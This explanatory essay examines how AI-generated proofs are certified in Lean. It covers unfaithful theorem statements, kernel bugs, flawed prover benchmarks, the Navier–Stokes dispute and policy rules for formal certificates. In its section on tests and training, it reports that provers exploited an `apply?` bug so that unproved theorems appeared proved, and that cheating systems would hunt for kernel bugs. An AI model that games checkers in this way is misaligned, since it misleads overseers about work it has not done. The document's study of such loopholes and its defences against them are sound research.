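Mathematicians answered all four questions for the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had worked through the questions for many of OpenAI's October papers, though he had no reason to think any paper would fail.

### Statements that don't match the claim

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a definition equivalent to this one:

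```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ (n a b c : ℕ), 3 ≤ n → ¬ (a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n)
```

The statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it. The code compiles because it only defines the statement, but no proof of the statement would compile. Someone trying to prove the theorem would probably notice the mistake.

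A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Instead of p + q = n, the altered version in effect requires only that (p + q) − n = 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the pair 3 + 3 works for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks. Of the 999,998 even numbers tested, only 6 equals 3 + 3.

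In OpenAI's October release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have mismatches. These are less suspicious, because OpenAI never claimed that the code always stated the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

A Lean expert can usually spot such a mismatch quickly, unless the statement depends on a long chain of new definitions, as the Hodge conjecture does, with more than 10,000 lines of them. The essential definitions for Axiom's classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

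That evidence counts against definitions that are too narrow, but not against ones that are too loose. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. If a definition were so loose that it covered extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

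Careful experts misstate theorems fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized and reviewed 50 statements from a leading journal, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. The team fixed the errors before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported another since.

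Automatic screening catches many unfaithful formal statements but misses some. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, tested it on 2,183 pairs of prose and Lean statements. Checking that the Lean code was well formed caught 41.2 percent of the unfaithful statements, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3 percent. Their own method tests what follows from a formal statement and what would imply it, then compares the results with what one would expect from the prose. It caught 89.6 percent and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of the faithful statements. However, any two theorems that Lean can prove are logically equivalent, even if their meanings differ, so the method can tell them apart only because it limits each automatic proof to 30 seconds.

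### Running the code and matching the theorem

Compiling a very large proof takes an unusually powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

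Code that compiles today may also fail under a later version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a review of 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. Two had stopped compiling under newer releases, although their theorems were still true. The review also found 13 sentences on the site that claimed more than the files proved.

Code that compiles can still prove less than it appears to. It may contain a `sorry`, assume the result as an axiom, or redefine a familiar term before stating the theorem. Comparator, a program in Lean's package registry, guards against all three. The user writes the intended theorem in a separate file, with a placeholder for the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then checks that the AI system's code proves that exact theorem from those axioms. A person still has to read the theorem and any new definitions it uses, but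 can ignore the millions of lines that prove it.

### The Collatz "disproof" and the kernel bug

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number N eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and replacing it with 3N + 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

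Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same method could have "proved" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The bug affected inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might be a label and a list of smaller trees. The tree type then appears inside another type, the list, and the kernel handles such nesting by generating an extra type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared from the extra type and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`. Lean's ordinary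 input process would have caught the expression, but Kumar's code sent the definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but the old version had an unrelated bug that let through an invalid expression used in the proof. Nanoda's fix had come out only a week before the report on Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. According to release notes from Lean (2026), Comparator gave no protection either, because it relied on the same kernel.

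Experience so far seems to offer little support for independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. When he wrote, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Two days later, the postmortem reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specializing in cybersecurity to find other bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. Nobody had used those bugs to publish a false theorem, but they are what a system that cheats would look for. A second checker helps most when its code is independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

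Lean's September release notes (2026) list three more kernel flaws that AI testing found and the developers fixed. The security site Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as predicting that this "is going to keep happening."

By October, Lean came with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and its proof of consistency under close human supervision. That proof removes one source of error, but the official kernel had to check it. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also still cause errors. The developers therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both languages.

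Announcing these kernels in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) warned that external checking did not yet scale to the largest proofs. But a month later, con-leche and con-ron finished checking the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof. If several up-to-date kernels accept a finished proof, a kernel bug is now a much smaller worry than an unfaithful statement.

### Faulty problems in tests and training

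Unfaithful statements are common in the problem sets that developers use to test provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, including MiniF2F and ProofNet. The checks produced 4,833 findings across roughly 10,000 problems.

That doesn't mean half the problems are wrong, because many appear in several versions, one problem can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. The most common type of warning, with 1,518 cases, was about possible division by zero, which Lean defines as zero. Only 398 findings came with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. Half of those were in one benchmark, ProverBench, where 199 findings involved an axiom or a `sorry`. If a file assumes the theorem as an axiom, a prover can cite that axiom as its proof.

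Faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven faults, all impossible to solve as written, and neither of the two provers they tested solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The original ProofNet had some statements that were too weak, and in their tests provers scored lower on a repaired version.

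In training, a model given a weak statement is rewarded for proving an easier theorem than the developer intended. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. One early CombiBench problem had an assumption that conflicted with a fact Lean could prove automatically, so a model could have proved any conclusion without doing the mathematics.

Even a few problems that are trivial by mistake can make up a large share of what a model solves when the other problems are hard. For example, if 100 of 10,000 training problems are trivial, and a model proves all of those but only 2 percent of the other 9,900, or 198, then the faulty problems make up about a third of the problems it solves.

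The effect of easily exploited faults may fade during training with GRPO, since the model stops learning from a problem once every attempt solves it. A fault that takes some skill to exploit could do more harm, because the model would earn rewards for getting better at finding it.

A model that proves a badly stated theorem has still written a valid proof and may learn something useful from it, but a loophole in the checking process can reward a model that has proved nothing. Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean's `apply?` tactic could make an unproved theorem look proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed solutions relied on this bug, two of them on PutnamBench. They don't establish that training taught the model to exploit it, but they expect provers to learn any loophole that increases their reward. The recommended defences are up-to-date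 software, a list of permitted axioms and the strictest available check for every reward.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even if all four questions have satisfactory answers, the prose proof in the accompanying paper could be wrong. This concern arose with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, the company proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when a smooth force acts on it. It released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. According to Jiang and colleagues, AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, then took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalize and check the result in Lean.

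Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper's own argument is correct. An AI system that has a faithful formal statement and a prose proof will usually count its translation as successful if Lean accepts any proof of the statement. To verify the prose proof, the system would also have to preserve the meaning of every definition, lemma and step.

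They demonstrate this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorization is wrong: at x = 0 it equals −1, while p(0) = 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The theorem is true and Lean has certified it, but the prose proof is still wrong.

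In the Navier–Stokes paper, one mismatch concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N is a kind of derivative and F is a known smooth function. The solution is φ = N⁻¹F. Let ‖G‖ᵣ be the largest size reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions then say, for constants C and K that depend on m,

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The Lean bound is weaker than the paper's because it depends on one more derivative of F. The paper splits F into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. Solving the equation can multiply a wave by roughly |k|, so four extra derivatives leave terms that shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms is finite whenever the exponent is above 2, so four derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent 4, so it needs five. This gives no reason to think the paper's lemma is false.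 Since F has derivatives of every order, the fifth always exists.

The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a pressure term by the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes. The Lean proof uses a different argument, which needs only an easier case of a theorem that the paper cites.

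Bastounis and colleagues have shown that Lean did not verify these parts of the prose argument. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the prose proof contains an error. The gap matters most to someone who wants to reuse a lemma. For example, a mathematician who needs the four-derivative bound has to check the paper's argument, because Lean verified only the five-derivative version.

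One reply is that people also change proofs when they formalize them. In *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026), Lee describes a project to formalize Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. The team replaced a very technical part with a more direct argument, and few would call that a failure. If a prose proof is wrong and the translator finds a correct one, people who care about the theorem are better off.

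Authors can also look for mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to the relevant passages, it described each discrepancy in under four minutes. They object that translating the Lean proof back into prose for comparison only creates another translation to check. That's true, but an error in that translation would make the explanation wrong without affecting the certificate.

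Resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose is provably harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for every program. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but a model may still be able to translate a particular paper, just as programmers can still show that many ordinary programs stop.

### Certainty without understanding

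A faithful, certified proof can leave mathematicians without an understanding of why a theorem is true. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark was harming mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but considered solutions only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A Lean certificate makes a solution more reliable but does not help mathematicians understand it.

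Someone who needs a theorem for an engineering calculation, or as one step in a longer proof, mainly needs it to be true. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, values mathematics above all for its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

Lee answers more directly that formalizing a proof can improve people's understanding of it. Formalizers have to decide exactly which assumptions a theorem needs, and they look for simpler arguments because the work is difficult. They can also change a number in a finished proof and see where Lean reports an error. After mathematicians had formalized the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, Liao improved an exponent in it from 12 to 11, changing a related constant from 1/9 to 1/8. Lee thinks the existing code would make the improvement quite easy to formalize.

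This is a better argument for formalizing by hand. A system that can write 13 million lines in 11 days has little need for a simpler proof, and people learn nothing from difficulties the machine has dealt with. Avigad and colleagues think that a coordinated effort to formalize mathematics could greatly expand discovery, but that a poorly managed one would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

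Still, a certificate can make trying to understand a proof less risky. Mathematicians can spend years studying a difficult prose proof and then find that it has a fatal gap. If a proof is certified and its formal statement matches the intended theorem, they know from the start that the theorem is true. They can also shorten and rearrange the proof as they study it, and use Lean to check each new version.

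## What follows for rules that require checkable formats

The burden of requiring checkable output depends mostly on what the rule covers. The table compares five versions that a journal, regulator or customer might adopt.

| Rule | Main cost | Main gain | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof of every final result, with free reasoning | Translation, and the loss of sound results that the system can't formalize | Readers don't have to check the proof | Developers pay for translation; users lose the missing results |
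| Formal reasoning throughout | The system has to express every idea formally, even those that fail | Errors come to light at each step | Developers, and users who get fewer solutions |
| Formal rewards in training only | The model gets no practice at skills no checker can score | A reward that is hard to exploit | Developers; users get a narrower model and no certificate |
| A formal proof or a clear "unchecked" label | Labelling, plus any translation the developer chooses to do | Users can decide for themselves | Users carry the risk of unchecked results |
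| A formal proof only where an error would be costly | Translation and specification in those areas | Protection for people whom an error would hurt | Developers in those areas and their customers |

A rule that requires formal reasoning throughout is the hardest to justify. It would severely limit what a model can do if the model writes Lean as badly as DeepSeek-R1 did on the FATE benchmark. Readers gain nothing extra, because the kernel checks a finished proof the same way however the system found it. Some developers may want to check every step, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, but they don't need a rule to do so.

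A rule about training would be difficult to enforce because nobody can tell from a model's answers which rewards shaped it. A regulator would have to inspect the training itself. The experiments with faulty verifiers suggest that an exact checker helps most when a model has learned to exploit its grader, and a developer with that problem already has good reason to use such a checker.

The other three rules concern final output, and the choice between them depends largely on how much harm a wrong result does.

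### When to accept only certified results

Suppose a user receives many results from an AI system. A share e of them are wrong, and the system can formalize a share q of the correct ones. A correct result is worth v to the user, and a wrong one costs L. If the user accepts everything, the average result is worth

(1 − e)v − eL.

If the user accepts only certified results, and no wrong result gets a certificate, the average is

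q(1 − e)v.

Accepting only certified results is therefore better when

L/v > (1 − q)(1 − e)/e.

The right-hand side is the number of correct results the user gives up for each wrong one avoided. It is 0.5 × 0.95/0.05 = 9.5 if the error rate is 5 percent and the system can formalize half of the correct results. The strict policy then makes sense only if a wrong result does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the system can formalize 90 percent of the correct results, the threshold falls to 1.9.

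Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) compares real error rates in papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review. Major errors, meaning those that required reworking a central claim, appeared in 5.95 percent of 656 papers from before August 2026 and 1.46 percent of 137 papers from August and September. The post's author, Tim Gehrunger, says many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting, which may explain the fall. But the later figure comes from only two papers with major errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent.

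| Error rate without certificates | Threshold if q = 50% | Threshold if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46% | 33.7 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 5.95% | 7.9 | 1.6 |

AI progress can lower the threshold by improving formalization, or raise it by improving prose proofs, which leaves fewer errors for a checkable format to prevent.

In OpenAI's October release, roughly 252 of the 722 papers had Lean code for their main theorem. If the three retracted papers were the only wrong ones, a strict rule requiring such code would have excluded 467 correct papers to avoid 3 wrong ones. That would be justified only if a wrong paper did at least 156 times as much harm as a correct paper did good. If 5.95 percent of the 722 papers were wrong, the rule would have excluded 427 correct papers and 43 wrong ones, and the threshold would drop to about 10. Few mathematics papers do that much harm by being wrong, so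 a strict rule would have been hard to justify for the whole release.

If OpenAI could eventually formalize all the correct papers, and waiting cost each of the excluded ones a tenth of its value, the thresholds would fall to about 16 and 1. On the other hand, formalization costs money. If trying to certify a result costs k on average, the condition becomes

L/v > [(1 − q)(1 − e) + k/v]/e.

With e = 5 percent, q = 90 percent and a cost of a tenth of v, the threshold doubles from 1.9 to 3.9.

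The formula also assumes that certificates are perfect and that nobody checks the other results. Suppose a fifth of the wrong results still get a certificate because their formal statements are unfaithful. The rule then prevents only four-fifths of the harm, and the threshold rises from 9.5 to 11.9. Inexpensive reviews raise the threshold more. If human or AI reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors without rejecting anything correct, requiring formal proofs can prevent only the remaining fifth. With half of the correct results formalized, the threshold rises from 9.5 to 47.5.

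A label lets each user apply the test. If every wrong result is among the unchecked ones, the error rate in that group is

e/[e + (1 − q)(1 − e)].

With e = 5 percent, this is 9.5 percent when the system can formalize half of the correct results and 34.5 percent when it can formalize 90 percent. An "unchecked" label therefore becomes a stronger warning as formalization improves. Using an unchecked result is worthwhile exactly when L/v is below the threshold, so users who know their own losses do at least as well with labels as under a strict rule.

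This argument fails when someone else suffers the loss. A company that installs unchecked software may save money while its customers suffer the harm from a security hole. Those customers never got to choose between the certified and the unchecked version, which is the best reason to require certificates in particular areas.

### What institutions ask for now

When OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. The group's recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians.

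AGMAI's advice is close to a rule that requires either a certificate or a label. AGMAI says an AI company should formalize the proofs it releases "as far as possible". If that would cause an unacceptable delay, the company should clearly state how much it has formalized, for example everything except accepted standard results. The formal proof should come with a challenge file for Comparator, the program that checks whether code proves the intended theorem.

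This advice applies only to papers that nobody yet understands. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual preprint, peer review and talks, but not a formal proof. For the other papers, it also recommends readable prose, citations of related ideas and a count of comparable problems that the model failed to solve, none of which a certificate provides.

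OpenAI consulted AGMAI before its October release and published statistics on attempted problems along with the Lean code. But it didn't follow the group's advice to put the papers in a repository that no AI company controlled. It put them in its own GitHub repository and said it was still exploring community-run alternatives.

Other mathematicians have made similarly flexible requests. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, ask authors to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate" to help reviewers, and suggest that professional organizations might insist on formal verification "when appropriate". The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the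 Age of AI* (2026) recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, and adds that authors remain responsible for their claims even after formal or AI-based checking.

Mathematicians have long asked for formal proofs selectively. In December 2020, Peter Scholze proposed formalizing one of his own theorems, mainly to make sure the proof was correct. As Lee recounts, a large team completed the project in July 2022. Nobody required the formalization, and spending 19 months on it would have made little sense if few people had intended to use the theorem.

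Journals have mostly focused on disclosure. According to Alper and colleagues, many already have guidelines for reporting the use of AI and other tools. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosure. Disclosure helps a reader estimate the error rate e but doesn't reduce that rate.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is dealing with a different problem. Its committee of 99 researchers says AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, STOC limits authors to five papers each and publishes every submission under its authors' names. Authors must also disclose substantive use of AI and send a 20 to 30 minute video explaining their work. According to the call for papers, proofs must be complete enough for readers to verify the main claims,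 but they don't have to be formal.

Requiring Lean proofs would do little to solve STOC's problem, because someone who can generate a paper they don't understand can increasingly generate its formal proof too. The video is a better test of understanding, and the limit on submissions protects reviewers' time more directly.

arXiv has also limited submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From October, each person could submit two papers a month. As the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, the limit applies to the person submitting and not to every author, so large groups can take turns. In October, arXiv received 42,000 new papers despite the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions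 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A formal-proof requirement would be a poor replacement for the cap, since most papers in physics or machine learning have no main theorem to prove.

No law or bill seems to require formal proofs of AI output either. The EU's AI Act requires risk management and testing for high-risk systems, and California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires formal proof. The closest precedent is the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, which reserves the highest of its seven assurance levels for products with a formally verified design. Most vendors seek certification at a lower level, so this is an example of requiring proof only where an error would do serious damage.

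### Software, where errors cost more

A bug in widely used software can do far more harm than one copy of the program does good, so L/v can easily exceed the threshold. Lean works for programs as well as mathematics. Its creator, Leo de Moura, explains in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that people can write code in Lean, state properties the code should have, and prove that it has them.

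Some companies already verify software or hardware because failures are so expensive. *Mathematics, AI, and Formalization* (Lee, 2026) gives the examples of Intel, Airbus, the encryption library s2n, the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. Intel had taken a $475 million charge in the 1990s over a division error in its Pentium chip. But verification by hand was expensive too. Proving seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C correct took about 20 person-years.

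CompCert provides some of the best evidence that this work prevents errors. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random programs and compared how different compilers translated them. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every ordinary compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. In about six years of processor time, they found no such error in the verified part of CompCert.

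That result bears on a dispute dating from 1979, when Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against formal program verification because people come to trust a proof by reading, criticizing and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) extend the argument to OpenAI's papers and object to automated proof on grounds of specification, regress and utility. For software, CompCert is a good counterexample to the general argument because its users can benefit from the proof without reading it, but the objection about specification is harder to answer.

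A specification is the formal statement of what a program should do, and it can be unfaithful in the same way as the statement of a theorem. This Lean specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order:

```
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem useless : Sorts (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program in the theorem ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list is sorted, so the kernel accepts the proof. To exclude this program, the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. That specification would still allow a program that takes a year to sort a hundred numbers.

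Most software is much harder to specify than sorting, and it also depends on unverified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate many computers. It found 16 bugs, all caused by false assumptions that the verified parts relied on, and most occurred where those parts interacted with unverified code. A rule that requires a proof but lets the developer choose the specification could therefore certify very little.

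In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested how well AI models can write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program satisfies it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. The last column of the table gives the threshold, assuming that 5 percent of unverified programs have a serious bug and that the benchmark's success rates equal the share of correct programs a model could verify.

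| Language | Specifications | Success rate | Threshold for L/v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 3.4 |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 44% | 10.6 |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 13.9 |

Part of the difference comes from automation. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. The three sets also contain different problems, so the gap isn't due only to the language. Dafny is more convenient, but its users have to trust its translator and the solver instead of a small kernel. A rule therefore has to specify which checkers it accepts, and requiring the strictest one could exclude many programs that a slightly weaker check would cover.

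Current models would probably score far higher than these 2025 results. Bursuc and colleagues noted that the best success rate on an older Dafny benchmark had already risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. If general models improve at verified software as quickly as they did at proving theorems in Lean, the difficulty of producing proofs will soon be a minor objection to requiring them.

Writing the specification may remain the bottleneck. VERINA, another 2025 benchmark, tested models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs for 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model got about half the specifications right and fewer than 5 percent of the proofs. Models have probably improved at both since then, but a kernel can reject a bad proof automatically, whereas a person has to notice a bad specification. For well-understood components such as encryption routines, file formats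 and compilers, experts can write one specification that many developers reuse. Those components are the best candidates for a requirement, because bugs in them can affect millions of users.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed going much further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want proofs about how an AI system's behaviour affects the world, and their scheme has three parts:

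- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would cover power stations, cables and demand. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout, and the verifier would have to prove the controller stays within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues treat each part as a matter of degree, so a developer could start with a rough model and a proof that only bounds a probability.

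The main difficulty is that the guarantee can't be better than the world model. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the model and the specification are adequate, and m the chance that they aren't. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + m.

If ε is one in a million but m is 1 percent, the overall limit is still about 1 percent. Making the proof a thousand times stricter would barely lower that limit.

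In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson similarly argues that a proof is about symbols, while the most serious threats from AI depend on a physical world that nobody can model in enough detail. A verifier can prove that a program never sends a particular command, but proving that the program's advice will never help anyone cause a disaster would require a model of people, biology and much else.

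Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Engineers design bridges with simplified models and allow a safety margin, and a model of a power grid can assume worse weather than anyone expects. Experts can also inspect a written model more easily than the billions of numbers in a neural network. This defence works well for a machine with a limited task and well-understood surroundings, but it is much weaker for a general assistant that can talk to anyone about anything.

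The British government's research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the proposal, with Dalrymple as its director at launch. Since 2024, the clearest progress relevant to the proposal has been in writing proofs. The verified Lean kernel con-leche fits the proposal unusually well because its environment is just a formal language and its specification is that it never accepts a false theorem. But faster provers do little to show that a model of a power grid or a hospital is right.

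For now, a rule requiring this kind of guarantee for every advanced AI system would come close to banning general-purpose ones. A narrower rule could require proofs about the software around a system, such as the program that limits which files an AI agent can open. The specification for such software is short, and the proof only has to model what happens inside the computer.

### Who would fall behind

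The competitiveness argument is that developers who have to produce checkable output will lose to rivals who don't. How strong this argument is depends on what the rule covers. If it covers only published results, developers can still use their models freely for internal research, with no loss of capability. They would have to pay to translate their results into a checkable format, and might have to publish later.

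Formalization can add little to the total effort because only successful attempts need it. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed and t the effort of formalizing one success, measured in attempts. Formalization then increases the effort of solving by a fraction st. If one attempt in ten succeeds and formalizing it takes as much effort as three attempts, the total rises by 30 percent. If almost every attempt succeeds, as on routine work, the same formalization about quadruples the total. A rule that covers every answer is therefore most burdensome for easy, routine work, where a certificate is often least useful.

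Losing results can hurt a developer more than the extra computation. At q = 50 percent, a company under a strict rule can sell or publish only half of its correct results, while an unregulated rival can offer all of them. Customers who don't mind occasional errors will prefer the rival. If only one country adopts the rule, its developers face this disadvantage, and users may still get unchecked results from abroad. Applying the rule to everything sold in a market, wherever the developer is based, avoids most of that problem, although domestic users still lose the results the rule excludes.

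The rule would cost some developers almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic already write Lean proofs of many of their mathematical results, and customers for encryption software may pay extra for a verified product. A developer whose system already proves nearly everything it attempts would gain an advantage over competitors whose systems can't, so large companies might support a strict rule. Smaller companies would find it harder to bear fixed costs, such as the powerful computers needed to compile very large proofs.

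A strict rule could also change which problems people work on. Alper and colleagues warn that researchers may choose questions for their suitability to automated mathematics instead of their deeper significance. Suppose a system can formalize 90 percent of its correct results in number theory but only 20 percent in an equally difficult field whose definitions Mathlib lacks. If only certified results count, an hour spent on number theory produces 4.5 times as many usable results, even if both fields are equally important. A label would weaken this incentive because uncertified work would still count for something.

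Developers could respond by formalizing the missing definitions, which would benefit everyone, but they might do it badly if all they need is a certificate. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), a review of the proposal by Avigad and colleagues, reports their view that a poor formalization of existing results is worse than none. They would rather discard deficient AI-written code and redo it, with plenty of help from AI, than clean it up. Under a strict rule, much of that work could fall to Mathlib's 28 maintainers, who don't profit from the certificates.

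Each developer also has a reason to wait, because the first company to publish in a neglected field pays for the missing definitions and competitors can then use them for free. Harvard CMSA recommends that subject experts guide the construction and maintenance of shared formal libraries. If a regulator or journal wants certificates from fields that Mathlib barely covers, someone will have to pay those experts before the rule takes effect.
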